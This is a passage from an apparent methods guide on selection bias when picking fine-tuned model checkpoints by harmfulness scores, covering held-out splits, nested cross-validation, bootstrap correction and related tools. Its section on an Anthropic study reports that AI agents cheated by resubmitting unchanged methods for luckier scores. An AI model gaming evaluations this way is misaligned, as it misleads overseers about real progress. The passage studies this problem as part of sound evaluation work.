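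The researcher can check whether one benchmark is harder by scoring a model she didn't select, such as the original model, on both. Suppose her chosen model gives harmful answers to 6% of the selection prompts and 14% of the new ones, while the original model goes from 8% to 15%. Most of the increase probably comes from harder prompts. If the original model had stayed at 8%, the increase could have come from lucky selection, a failure to transfer to the new prompts, or both. Testing on separate prompts of the same kind as the selection prompts helps to tell these apart, because lucky selection would lead to more harmful answers there too. If she has the resources, she should report results on both kinds of prompts.

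### How many prompts to put in each set

With 100 selection prompts and 200 report prompts, the standard errors at a 10% harmfulness rate are 3.0 and 2.1 points. The next table compares this split with other ways of dividing the same 300 prompts. The last two columns give estimates of the average true harmfulness rate of the candidate she would choose, assuming, as before, 30 candidates whose true rates vary around 10% with a standard deviation of 2 points.

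| Selection / report prompts | Standard error, selection | Standard error, report | Chosen model's true rate, independent scores | Chosen model's true rate, correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 250 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 8.3% | 7.0% |
| 100 / 200 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 7.7% | 6.6% |
| 150 / 150 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| 200 / 100 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 7.2% | 6.3% |

If she chose with all 300 prompts, the model's true rate would be 6.9% with independent scores or 6.2% with correlated ones. Choosing with only 100 therefore makes the model 0.8 or 0.4 points less safe on average, but the figure she publishes is right on average. Without the split, she would publish about 4.6% for a model whose true rate is 6.9%, or about 5.6% for one whose true rate is 6.2%.

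The published figure also becomes less precise. At a rate of around 10%, a 95% confidence interval extends about 4.2 percentage points either way with 200 prompts and 3.4 with 300. If the model gives no harmful answers, 200 prompts support the claim that its true rate is below about 1.5%, while 300 prompts chosen in advance would support a limit of about 1%.

Increasing the selection set from 100 to 200 prompts makes the chosen model only 0.3 to 0.5 points safer, but it raises the standard error of the published result from 2.1 to 3.0 points, so it makes sense for a paper to keep more prompts for the reported result. A company that cares most about finding the safest model could use all 300 prompts for selection and write new ones for the final test.

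Some collections are too small to divide this way. The earlier evaluations listed in *HarmBench* include sets of 40, 42 and 50 harmful behaviours. Keeping two-thirds of a 40-prompt set for the report leaves 27 prompts, which gives a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points at a 10% rate. Rotating the split, so that every prompt is used in turn for choosing settings and for reporting the result, uses a small collection more efficiently.

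A small report set can be enough to detect a large effect. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) used the 100 harmful instructions in JailbreakBench to test the effect of removing one direction from a model's internal activity. Chat models that had refused nearly all the instructions largely lost the ability to refuse. But a hundred prompts are too few to reliably distinguish between two learning rates when the resulting models' harmfulness rates differ by 2 points.

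### Setting a utility floor

A candidate can get a very low harmfulness score because fine-tuning has damaged it. In *HyperSafe*, Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026) tested OneShot, a repair method that trains a fine-tuned model on a single safety example, on a Llama model that had been trained on multiple-choice science questions. The model's harmfulness rate fell from 41.7% to 0.1%, but its accuracy on the science questions fell from 86.6% to 18.8%, worse than guessing among four options.

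A high learning rate can damage a model so badly that it writes gibberish. Whether that lowers its harmfulness score depends on the judge. The SORRY-Bench judge labels replies by whether they could directly help with the request, so it should count gibberish as safe. Llama Guard marked many single-letter replies as unsafe in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' tests, so it could make the same model look dangerous.

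The floor should cover the task the researcher trained the model for, the model's general ability, and its willingness to answer harmless requests. She should also check that its replies to the safety prompts make sense. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting the perplexity of these replies, which measures how unlikely the text is according to another language model. A high value can be a sign that the judge was labelling nonsense.

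A floor is useful only if its test can detect the losses that matter. Chen and colleagues used 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 mathematics problems and 200 instruction-following prompts. They rejected a model if its 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the original model's interval. With so few questions, a model could lose up to about 11 to 13 points and still pass.

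Several models came close to that limit. The instruction-following score fell for all ten methods the study reported, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their test can rule out a collapse but can't show that ability is unchanged. In its summary of the study, Anthropic wrote that the methods worked "without degrading capabilities", a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

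A stricter rule would accept a candidate only if the researcher can show that its utility loss is small. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and she wants 95% confidence that fine-tuning has lowered its accuracy by less than 3 percentage points. Even if she observes no drop, she needs about 1,450 questions if the two models' scores are independent, and fewer if both models tend to get the same questions right. A candidate just above the floor may have passed by luck, so she should use fresh questions for the published utility score too.

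### Breaking ties

With 100 selection prompts, the lowest score often belongs to one of several candidates that are about equally safe. The researcher can treat every eligible candidate within one standard error of the best score as tied, then choose the mildest setting among them. She could define "mildest" as the lowest learning rate and, if two candidates share it, the fewest steps.

Suppose the best candidate scores 6% on the selection set, with a standard error of 2.4 points. Every candidate at 8.4% or below then counts as tied. She picks the mildest of these because smaller changes to the weights are less likely to cause damage that her tests don't cover. But the mildest candidate may be somewhat less safe than the best one. If a difference of 2 points matters to her, she should use a narrower margin or more prompts.

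The standard error of a single score can make this margin too wide, because all the candidates answer the same prompts. If two candidates receive different verdicts on a fraction d of n prompts, the standard error of the difference between their scores is approximately √(d/n). With 100 prompts and different verdicts on 3.6% of them, that is 1.9 percentage points. The rule also needs an exception when the best score is zero, because the usual formula then gives a standard error of zero. For that case, she could decide beforehand to treat candidates with no more than two harmful answers as tied.

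Breaking ties in harmfulness by accuracy can greatly improve utility. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-8B on mathematics with SafeLoRA. One checkpoint had a harmfulness rate of 2.50% and solved 49.73% of the mathematics problems, while another had a rate of 3.18% and solved 67.78%. On a set of 300 prompts, the two harmfulness rates would be within one standard error of each other, so a rule that broke ties by accuracy would choose the second checkpoint and gain 18 percentage points of accuracy.

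### Using a second judge

Fresh prompts can't reveal a judge's mistakes, so the researcher can score the report set with both the judge she used for selection and a second judge. If the chosen model won partly because of the first judge's mistakes, it should score worse relative to the other models under the second judge.

The Center for AI Safety's collection *HarmBench Classifiers* (2024) includes a main classifier built on Llama 2 and another built on Mistral. The model page for *HarmBench-Mistral-7b-val-cls* describes the Mistral version as the official validation classifier. A researcher can tune with the Mistral classifier and keep the main one for the final score.

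Djuhera and colleagues used Llama Guard for their main results, then rescored SafeMERGE and its competitors with another safety classifier, ShieldGemma. The harmfulness rates were 0.2 to 1.3 points lower in every case, and the differences between methods were much the same. This is reasonable evidence that SafeMERGE's advantage didn't come from exploiting mistakes specific to Llama Guard, though the two classifiers could share some mistakes. Both were also applied to the same prompts, so the check can't show whether SafeMERGE did well partly by luck on those prompts.

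The choice of judge can affect which step count looks best. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on general instructions, Llama Guard flagged fewer answers as harmful at the end of training than after the first epoch, but the SORRY-Bench judge classified more answers as complying with harmful requests. A model can comply without giving dangerous information, so the two judges were partly measuring different things. Before starting the sweep, the researcher has to decide which judge matches her claim.

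### Choosing without looking at safety

The researcher can avoid splitting her safety prompts by choosing a candidate without using its safety score. If she always takes the last checkpoint at a learning rate she fixed beforehand, or picks the candidate with the best task accuracy, she can report harmfulness on all 300 prompts without her choice inflating the result.

If she chooses on grounds unrelated to safety, she gives up the chance to find a safer candidate. Under the assumptions in the table of splits, she would get a model with a true rate of 10% on average, compared with 6.6% to 7.7% if she chose with 100 safety prompts. Taking the final checkpoint also works badly if the model deteriorates late in training, as Rice and colleagues saw in adversarial training. It works better when later checkpoints are about equally good, as in Chang and colleagues' experiments.

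Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue for choosing settings by task accuracy. Many studies of fine-tuning and safety pick settings with no clear connection to what a user wants from the model, which makes their results hard to compare. People usually tune for performance on their task, so a safety measurement at the most accurate checkpoint describes a model that somebody might use.

They fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models on four tasks with checkable answers. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, with two matrix sizes and two selections of layers. Saving a checkpoint after each of five epochs gave 20 candidates for each model and task. They kept the learning rate at 2×10⁻⁴, so the study doesn't show how the approach would work for choosing a learning rate. To measure safety, they used 1,840 harmful prompts from four sources.

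For ordinary LoRA, they kept the most accurate checkpoint. For SafeLoRA, they reported both the most accurate checkpoint and the one with the lowest harmfulness rate. The table shows the Llama-8B results, with accuracy first and harmfulness second.

| Task | LoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, least harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 68.46% / 6.93% | 67.78% / 3.18% | 49.73% / 2.50% |
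| Science with reasoning | 74.07% / 3.62% | 69.93% / 6.72% | 67.73% / 3.29% |
| Multiple-choice science | 85.60% / 6.51% | 85.60% / 5.17% | 82.78% / 1.75% |
| Yes/no reading questions | 90.81% / 7.78% | 90.69% / 10.02% | 90.44% / 7.11% |

Across all four models, the least harmful SafeLoRA checkpoint was safer than the LoRA checkpoint in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task. The most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint was safer in only 11. So in four combinations, the choice of checkpoint determined whether SafeLoRA seemed to help or harm safety. In one of those four, however, the most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint was less safe than LoRA by only 0.03 points.

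On the science task with reasoning, the two SafeLoRA checkpoints in the table differ by 3.4 points. With 1,840 prompts and a harmfulness rate of 5%, selection inflation from picking the best of 20 equally safe candidates would lower the score by about 1 point at most. Most of the gap therefore probably reflects a real difference between the models. The comparison between LoRA and the least harmful SafeLoRA checkpoint is still unfair, because only SafeLoRA's checkpoint was chosen for safety.

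Choosing settings by accuracy inflates the accuracy score instead of the safety score. Vishnubhotla and colleagues report the same accuracy they used for the choice, and for multiple-choice science they measured it on only 389 questions. High accuracy on a task also doesn't guarantee sensible replies to other prompts. The LoRA checkpoint of Qwen-4B that was most accurate on multiple-choice science had a harmfulness rate of 48.74%, compared with 27.01% for the original model, though some of the increase probably comes from nonsensical replies misjudged as harmful.

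### Held out from training but used for tuning

Researchers sometimes describe prompts as held out when they have only kept them out of training. Aliev and colleagues attached a small network to a fine-tuned model to recognise harmful prompts and make the model refuse them. They trained this network on prompts from BeaverTails and tested it on 700 others, as well as on AdvBench and HEx-PHI, two collections not used in training. Keeping the test prompts out of training protects the result from leakage.

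To create the network for a new model, HyperSafe first runs ordinary calibration prompts through that model. Aliev and colleagues compared five calibration set sizes, from 10 to 200 prompts, on four of the 12 tasks held out from training. They made 50 the default because average accuracy stopped improving there. Their main results for Llama include the same four tasks, with the same accuracy figures at the default setting, so those results include tasks that were used to choose the setting.

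The resulting inflation is probably tiny, because average accuracy was 61.6% with 50 calibration prompts and 61.7% with 200. Readers can also check results that the comparison didn't use, including the other eight tasks and AdvBench and HEx-PHI, where harmfulness was similarly close to zero. Harmfulness alone would have been a poor basis for the choice, because it was lowest, at 0.0%, with 10 or 25 calibration prompts, and with 10 the system refused so many harmless requests that average accuracy was about 3 points lower.

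### An Anthropic study with a separate final test

Chen and colleagues separated selection from testing more carefully. For each of ten safety problems, their AI agents tried to improve the score on three to five benchmarks. The agents knew the benchmarks' names but couldn't see the test questions, and they didn't know that another benchmark was held out.

After the search, the researchers chose the leading method that did best on the held-out benchmark. They recognised that this choice turned the benchmark into a selection set. For the final test, they used Petri, a tool in which one language model invents scenarios and holds conversations with the model under test. They did not use Petri's results to select anything in this experiment. The chosen methods beat the original models on Petri for almost every problem and length of conversation.

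They also reported held-out benchmark results for the method that ranked first in the agents' search. It beat the original model on all ten problems. They hadn't used the held-out score to pick this method, so selection didn't inflate the result. The same benchmark can therefore give an unbiased score for one model and a biased score for another, depending on how the researchers chose each.

The scores from the search are less reliable. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. Chen and colleagues say that the agents' figure is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, and that the humans had no chance to revise their ideas. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the 65-point difference, but the comparison doesn't show how much better the agents' methods are.

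Some agents tried to exploit this noise. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 proposed methods for cheating, and in 26 of those the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. One such rerun reached the top three in its ranking. A lucky rerun gains no lasting benefit when the final test plays no part in the search.

In another experiment, an agent used Petri scores to guide its fine-tuning of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 solutions and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The 65% appears to be the best result on the same Petri audit that guided the search. If so, the audit was not an independent test of that result, and the true gap is probably somewhat larger than 7 points.

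## Nested evaluation when there are too few prompts to split

A researcher with 300 prompts, or only 40, may not want to set aside a third of them for choosing a candidate. She can instead rotate the prompts, using each one to help choose a candidate in some rounds and to score the chosen candidate in another. This requires no further training because her score matrix already contains every candidate's result on every prompt.

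### Rotating the prompts

1. Divide the 300 prompts at random into five groups of 60, called folds, keeping different versions of the same request together.
2. Set one fold aside. Use the other 240 prompts to choose among the 30 candidates, applying the whole selection rule, including the utility floor and any rule for ties.
3. Record the chosen candidate's harmfulness rate on the 60 prompts set aside.
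4. Repeat with each of the other folds, then average the five rates and publish the result.
5. Apply the same rule to all 300 prompts to decide which candidate to release.

Each round scores the chosen candidate on prompts that weren't used to choose it, so luck on those prompts can't affect the choice.

As a smaller example of the arithmetic, suppose there are three candidates and 30 prompts, split into three folds of ten. The table shows the number of harmful answers in each fold.

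| Candidate | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 |

Candidate A has the lowest total, so the usual report would give its rate of 6 out of 30, or 20%. With rotation, the researcher first sets fold 1 aside and compares the candidates on the other two folds. A gave five harmful answers there, B four and C eight, so the researcher picks B, which gave three harmful answers in fold 1. With fold 2 aside, the researcher picks A, which gave four harmful answers to B's five, and counts A's two in fold 2. With fold 3 aside, the researcher picks A again and counts its three in fold 3. The held-out counts add up to 8 out of 30, or 27%.

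The two figures differ because A's lead comes from the ten prompts in fold 1. When those prompts are held out, B does better on the rest and is chosen, so A's good result on fold 1 never enters the rotated score.

### What the rotated score measures

The 27% combines results from A and B, so it estimates how harmful a model will be, on average, if the researcher picks it from these candidates with this rule, not how harmful A or B is. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* makes the same point about cross-validation in medicine, where the error rate describes the method of building a model rather than any one model. A researcher who rotates should therefore write that her selection procedure produces models with a harmfulness rate of about 7%, not that checkpoint 17 has a rate of 7%.

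The rotated score is slightly too high on average, because the choice in each round uses 240 prompts, while the final choice uses all 300. If the 30 true rates again vary around 10% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the scores are independent, the rotated score averages 7.1% and the released model's true rate averages 6.9%.

If the same candidate wins all five rounds, the rotated score is that candidate's ordinary score on all 300 prompts. This doesn't show that the ordinary score was unbiased, because rotation gives the right answer on average over many possible sets of prompts, not for each set. Among equally safe candidates, a very lucky one is more likely to win every round, and the rotated score is then too low. When the rounds disagree, the score tends to be too high, and the two errors cancel out on average. The researcher therefore has to commit to rotation before she sees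 whether the rounds agree.

### When the rounds choose different candidates

If different candidates win in different rounds, she should still release the one with the best score across all 300 prompts. Releasing the one with the best score on its own fold would be a new selection based on only 60 prompts. She should also report how many rounds each candidate won.

Disagreement matters little when the winners are neighbouring checkpoints from one run, because they answer most prompts the same way. If the winners come from different learning rates and have different weaknesses, 300 prompts are too few to tell which is safest. She could then write more prompts or default to the mildest of the tied settings.

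She also can't treat the five rates as independent measurements. Each round uses 240 prompts to choose a candidate, and any two rounds share 180 of them. The prompts that score one round also help to choose the candidate in the other four. Dividing the spread of the five rates by √5 can therefore give a standard error that is too small. *Validating the validation*, a reanalysis of models that predict the biological activity of chemicals, cites simulations by Varoquaux in which the standard error across folds considerably understated the true error. Those simulations retrained a model for each fold, which adds a source of dependence that a finished score matrix doesn't have.

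To get a better interval, she can draw new sets of 300 prompts at random from her own, with repeats allowed, and redo the whole rotation on each set. She must keep all copies of a prompt in the same fold, or she could use the same prompt both to choose a candidate and to score it.

Rotation still gives a more precise result than a single split, because every prompt contributes to the published score. With 40 prompts and a harmfulness rate of 10%, the standard error is roughly 4.7 percentage points, compared with 5.8 for a single split that reports on 27 prompts. The true standard error for rotation is somewhat uncertain because the rounds depend on each other.

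### Retraining in every fold

Rotation is related to nested cross-validation but takes less compute. Statisticians developed nested cross-validation for problems where the same examples have to train a model, choose its settings and test it. Ordinary cross-validation divides the examples into folds and tests on each fold in turn, after training on the others. According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, the statistician Stone was the first to distinguish clearly between using cross-validation to choose a model and using it to assess one.

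Nested cross-validation chooses the settings and scores the result in separate loops, one inside the other. The outer loop sets a fold aside for the final score. The inner loop divides the remaining examples into folds of their own and uses them to choose the settings. The researcher then trains a model with those settings on everything outside the outer fold and tests it on that fold. With 30 settings and five folds in each loop, this means training 5 × (5 × 30 + 1) = 755 models. A safety researcher avoids this retraining because her harmful prompts are not training data, so setting 60 of them aside doesn't change any of the candidate models.

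In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, Varma and Simon (2006) showed how misleading a score can be without the outer loop. They generated at least 1,000 artificial data sets, each with 40 samples described by 6,000 random numbers that stood for gene activity. Each set had two equal-sized classes that didn't really differ, so no classifier could do better than a 50% error rate on new data.

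For each data set, they chose the settings with the lowest cross-validated error and recorded that error. It was below 30% on 18.5% of the data sets for a classifier with one setting to tune, and on 38% for a support vector machine with two. Random guessing would get an error below 30%, or at most 11 mistakes in 40, only about 0.3% of the time. The tuned classifiers did no better than chance on independent data. Nested cross-validation gave error estimates very close to those on independent data, both for these data sets and for others in which ten genes did differ.

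*Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a later paper on predicting the properties of chemicals from their structure, also found in simulations that the outer loop gave unbiased error estimates, and called those from the inner loop "untrustworthy".

The loops can correct only for choices that the researcher repeats inside them. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, used five outer and five inner folds to predict 484 outcomes for teenagers and their families, with up to 15,160 models for each outcome. They had adjusted the range of settings by trial and error on the data, a step the loops don't repeat. As an extra check on overfitting, they developed everything on half of their 4,242 families and kept the other half for a single run after peer review.

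The same limit applies to rotating harmful prompts. Rotation works for a grid of candidates that a researcher fixed and trained without consulting the prompts. It can't correct for revisions she made to her training data after reading the model's failures.

### The argument that nesting is unnecessary

Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, asked whether someone who simply wants a good classifier needs the outer loop. Cawley had earlier helped make the case for it. In 2010, he and Talbot compared two versions of a classifier on 13 data sets: a simple one with a single width setting for all input variables, and a flexible one with a separate setting for each. The flexible version had the lower error by the score used for tuning. But under nested cross-validation, the simple version was significantly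 better on seven data sets and the flexible one on only one. The flexible version's many settings had given it more opportunities to fit the tuning data by chance.

In the newer study, Wainer and Cawley tested 12 classification algorithms on 115 real data sets. They used half of each data set to choose an algorithm, once by nested cross-validation and once by "flat" cross-validation, which uses the tuning score itself. They measured the chosen algorithms on the other half, and repeated this six times with different halves.

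The two procedures chose the same algorithm 62% of the time, compared with 8% for a random choice. Agreement was 71% when the researchers offered only the three best algorithms. To judge the disagreements, they used the typical error of the nested estimate to set a threshold below which a difference in accuracy is irrelevant. The difference in accuracy between the two choices was, on average, 0.4 percentage points below this threshold. On the 32 data sets with at least 2,000 examples, agreement rose to 71% for all 12 algorithms and 80% for the best three.

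These results support choosing by the biased score, but Wainer and Cawley accept that flat cross-validation still overstates accuracy. The bias doesn't harm the choice as long as it is about equal for every algorithm. They say their conclusion doesn't apply to a scientist who wants to show that one algorithm is better than another. On average, gradient boosting ranked first of the 12 algorithms by the flat score and third by the nested score. They think this may be because it had one more setting to tune than its two closest rivals. They are less confident about algorithms with many settings, because the ones they tested had at most three.

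A safety researcher can accept this result and still rotate, because rotation in the procedure above changes only the published number. She chooses the candidate with all 300 prompts, as she would have done without rotation.

### Correcting the winner's score by resampling

Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017), in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*, reach a similar correction by random resampling, known as bootstrapping. Applied to the score matrix, their method works like this:

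1. Draw 300 prompts at random from the 300, putting each one back before the next draw. Some prompts will appear several times and about 110 won't appear at all.
2. Choose the best candidate on the prompts drawn, counting repeats.
3. Score it on the prompts that weren't drawn.
4. Repeat a few hundred times and average the scores.

The corrected figure again describes the selection procedure rather than a single checkpoint. It is a little more pessimistic than the rotated score because a sample with repeats contains less information than 300 different prompts. Selection based on such a sample is about as noisy as selection based on 150 different prompts.

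The next table compares the methods in the running example. Its figures are averages calculated by assuming that the scores are independent and the true rates vary by 2 points.

| Method | Published rate | Released model's true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on all 300 prompts | 4.6% | 6.9% |
| Separate sets of 100 and 200 prompts | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Five-fold rotation | 7.1% | 6.9% |
| Bootstrap correction | 7.4% | 6.9% |

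If the scores have a correlation of 0.8, the released model has a true rate of 6.2%, while the rotated score averages 6.3% and the bootstrapped score 6.4%. Both estimates are slightly too high, which is the cautious direction, and both methods still use every prompt to choose the model, which produces a better one.

In their own experiments, Tsamardinos and colleagues found that the correction estimated the bias about as well as nested cross-validation did, without training any new models. The resampling also gives confidence intervals, which were accurate or somewhat too wide on real data. To save computing time, they also use resampling after each fold to test whether a setting is significantly worse than the current leader, and stop training with that setting if it is. This typically made the process two to five times faster. A safety researcher could likewise generate and judge fewer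 answers by dropping clearly unsafe candidates before they have answered all 300 prompts.

When some prompts are versions of the same request, she should resample whole requests instead of single prompts. *Confidence Interval Estimation of Predictive Performance in the Context of AutoML (2024)* describes a related variant that resamples whole folds to save time, since a data set with 1,000 examples and ten folds then has only ten units to resample. Ten units would be too few for most safety evaluations, but 100 distinct requests would be workable.

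### SIREN

Zhang and colleagues propose a method called SIREN for reporting results after a search. It starts with a frozen shortlist of candidates and a pool of evaluation questions that the search never used. SIREN splits the pool in half at random, uses one half to compare the candidates and the other to score them, and averages the results over ten such splits.

SIREN gives every candidate a weight in each split, whereas rotation picks a single winner. The weights come from the softmax formula, which makes them proportional to exp(s/τ), where s is the candidate's score on the first half and τ is a setting called the temperature. A low temperature puts nearly all the weight on the best candidate, while a high one spreads it evenly. The result for the split is the weighted average of the candidates' scores on the second half.

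Softmax weights make the confidence interval more reliable because they change smoothly with the scores, whereas a single winner can change abruptly when two candidates are nearly tied. To compute the interval, SIREN calculates how much each question contributed to the final figure, both by scoring the candidates and by shifting their weights. It then multiplies these contributions thousands of times by random numbers drawn from a bell curve and measures how much the total varies. Zhang and colleagues call this a multiplier bootstrap. In simulations with two candidates, 95% intervals for a single winner contained the right value as little as 89.8% of the time. With softmax weights, the intervals contained it 93.7% to 96.0% of the time, and they also worked with as few as 100 questions.

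Another simulation measured selection inflation directly. Every candidate had the same true accuracy, about 59.6%, and answered 500 questions. The best score was too high by 1.5 points on average with three candidates and by 4.0 points with 50. The formula for independent candidates, which ignores shared questions, gives 1.9 and 4.9 points. SIREN's error was never more than 0.3 points. When one team searched 50 candidates and another searched three, the first team had the higher best score 94% of the time, even though all the candidates were equally accurate.

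Wider error bars would not have solved the problem. In a similar simulation by Zhang and colleagues, a conventional 95% interval around the best of 50 scores contained the true value only 49.3% of the time, and every miss overstated performance.

Zhang and colleagues also tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, with 11 open models and two automatic methods of tuning the instructions. Each search used 100 questions and left a shortlist of six or ten candidates, which they compared on more than 1,000 other questions. The table gives the average difference from a reference value, in percentage points.

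| Subject and search method | Best score | SIREN |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | −0.20 |

The best score also led to more wrong conclusions about whether tuning had helped. Its conclusions matched the reference in 109 of 176 cases, compared with 167 for SIREN.

This comparison favours SIREN, because the reference value follows SIREN's weighting rule. The experiments set the temperature to 1, and accuracy only ranges from 0 to 1, so the weights were almost equal. A candidate with 35% accuracy gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one with 25%. The reference is therefore close to the shortlist's average, which the best candidate should beat even without luck.

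Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the differences partly reflect the two rules. When they compared each method with a target that matched its own rule, the average error was 0.22 points for the best score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both identified the effect of tuning correctly in 165 of 176 cases. This comparison treats the observed scores as the true ones, so it can't measure the luck already in them, and the selection inflation could have been larger than 0.22 points.

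They also compared SIREN with a full nested cross-validation for one model on the law questions, repeating the search 20 times. SIREN's figure averaged 32.69%, while the same weighting rule scored 32.03% on the outer folds. The two figures are close, but the comparison covered only one configuration.

For a researcher who releases one checkpoint, rotation with her actual selection rule is simpler than SIREN, because she would have to lower SIREN's temperature a long way before its weighting approximated her choice. At a temperature of 1, SIREN's estimate would be roughly the average harmfulness of her whole sweep, or about 10% for a model whose true rate is nearer 7%. At 0.01, a lead of one point multiplies a candidate's weight by 2.7, which is closer to selecting a single checkpoint but also closer to the abrupt changes that made the intervals unreliable.

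SIREN also requires evaluation questions that weren't used in the tuning. With a fixed grid, the harmful prompts haven't influenced any candidate, so she can use all 300. If she has used them to drop some learning rates early or to revise the training data, she needs new prompts.

### Answering many questions from one holdout

Rotation and resampling deal with a single choice at the end of a sweep. Researchers who expect to tune adaptively for months can instead access the held-out prompts through a program that limits how much each result reveals about them. Dwork and colleagues' Thresholdout and Blum and Hardt's Ladder both do this.

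Thresholdout needs two sets of prompts, an open set that the researcher can use freely and a hidden set that only the program can access. When she requests a candidate's harmfulness rate, the program calculates it on both sets and compares the two rates with some random noise added. If they differ by less than a threshold, it returns the rate from the open set, so she learns only that the hidden rate is roughly the same. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden rate with noise added and subtracts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, the program stops returning rates.

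With 300 prompts, each set would have 150. At a harmfulness rate of 10%, the difference between the two rates for a candidate chosen in advance would have a standard error of 3.5 points. The researcher would need a threshold of about 7 points to keep chance differences from using up the budget. But on 150 prompts, the best of 30 equally safe, independent candidates would look only about 5 points safer than it is. Even before the added noise, the difference would stay under the threshold about three times in four, and the program would return the inflated score.

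A lower threshold doesn't help much, because about a third of candidates would exceed a threshold of 3.5 points by chance. Thresholdout becomes practical with thousands of prompts. With 10,000 prompts in each set, chance differences have a standard error of 0.4 points, so a threshold of one point would work.

The Ladder needs only a hidden set and reports only the best score so far. When the researcher submits a candidate, the program compares the candidate's score with the record. If it beats the record by more than a fixed margin, it becomes the new record. Otherwise the program shows the old record again, and she learns only that the candidate wasn't clearly better.

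In one version, the program automatically sets the margin to one standard error of the difference between the new candidate and the record holder. If their verdicts differ on 3.6% of 300 prompts, the margin is 1.1 points, and the new candidate has to give at least four fewer harmful answers than the record holder. This is a reasonable rule for ignoring trivial improvements.

However, it doesn't remove selection inflation at this size. With 30 independent candidates that each have a true rate of 10%, the lowest score averages 6.5% and the margin is about 2.4 points. The final record lies between the lowest score and that score plus the margin, so it averages between 6.5% and 8.9%, which is still too low. Blum and Hardt's guarantee for adaptive submissions is too loose to help. Ignoring a constant factor, it allows an error of (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n prompts, which is 31 percentage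 points for 30 submissions and 300 prompts.

With a few hundred prompts, either program could slow the loss of information during a long project, but the researcher would still need fresh prompts for the result she publishes.

### Rotating over harm categories and training seeds

The researcher can also build each fold from whole harm categories. With SORRY-Bench, she could set aside four of the 44 categories at a time. In each of 11 rounds, she would use 400 prompts to choose a candidate and the other 40 to score it. The average of the 11 scores depends much less on which categories she sets aside than the result of a single split by category.

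She can compare this figure with the one from an ordinary rotation that uses 11 random folds. Both rotations score every prompt once, so a difference between them can't come from one set of prompts being harder. If the random folds give 7% and the category folds 9%, the rule probably favours candidates that suit the categories used to choose them. The comparison tests only the choice of candidate, because all the candidates learned from the same training data, which may have covered every category.

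To rotate over training seeds, she has to train more models. Suppose she trains with three seeds at each of the five learning rates. That makes 15 runs instead of five, with 90 checkpoints and 27,000 answers to judge. In each round, she sets aside one seed and one fold of prompts. She uses the other two seeds and four folds to choose a learning rate and step count, averaging the scores of the two models at each setting. She then takes the model trained with the seed she set aside, at the chosen setting, and scores it on the fold she set aside. The average over all 15 rounds supports a claim about the recipe, because the seed and prompts used to score a setting in each round were not used to choose it.

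Three seeds still give only a rough estimate. If runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, this variation alone gives their mean a standard error of about 1.2 points. Retraining only the winning setting would take less compute, but if the researcher chose it with all 300 prompts, she would need new prompts to score the retrained models.

To claim that the recipe works on other training data, she would also need to split the fine-tuning examples into parts and repeat the whole sweep with each part left out in turn. With five parts, that takes 25 training runs for one seed and 75 for three.

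## Comparing methods, searching for the worst case, and reporting the choice

Papers that propose a fine-tuning method usually compare it with older ones, and a researcher who tries more candidates with her own method than with the others can make hers look safer when it isn't. Suppose two methods produce models with a true harmfulness rate of 10%. She tries 30 independent candidates with her own method and runs the other method once at its default settings, scoring everything on the same 300 prompts. Her best candidate will score about 6.5% on average and the other method 10%, so her method will appear about 3.5 percentage points safer.

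Ignoring ties, her method will come out ahead about 97% of the time, because all 31 models are equally safe and the single model from the other method has only a 1 in 31 chance of getting the lowest score. A conventional significance test at the 5% level would wrongly find her method safer in roughly a quarter of such comparisons, instead of one in 40. If all the scores have a correlation of 0.8, the expected gap falls to about 1.6 points, but her method still comes out ahead just as often.

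Fresh prompts would remove this false lead, but they wouldn't help if the other method's default settings are poor, because then its model really is worse than it could be.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, found that this had probably happened to an older family of unlearning methods. Gradient ascent trains a model away from the answers it should forget, and some variants add a term that protects its other answers. Many researchers considered these methods ineffective. After Wang and colleagues tuned the weight of the protective term, one variant, GD, did better than the newer method NPO in several tests. When Llama-2-7B had to forget 10% of the TOFU data, GD cut the extraction strength of the forgotten answers from 0.83 to 0.10, while NPO cut it to 0.37. When the model had to forget 5%, NPO did better, with an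 extraction strength of 0.11 compared with 0.34 for GD.

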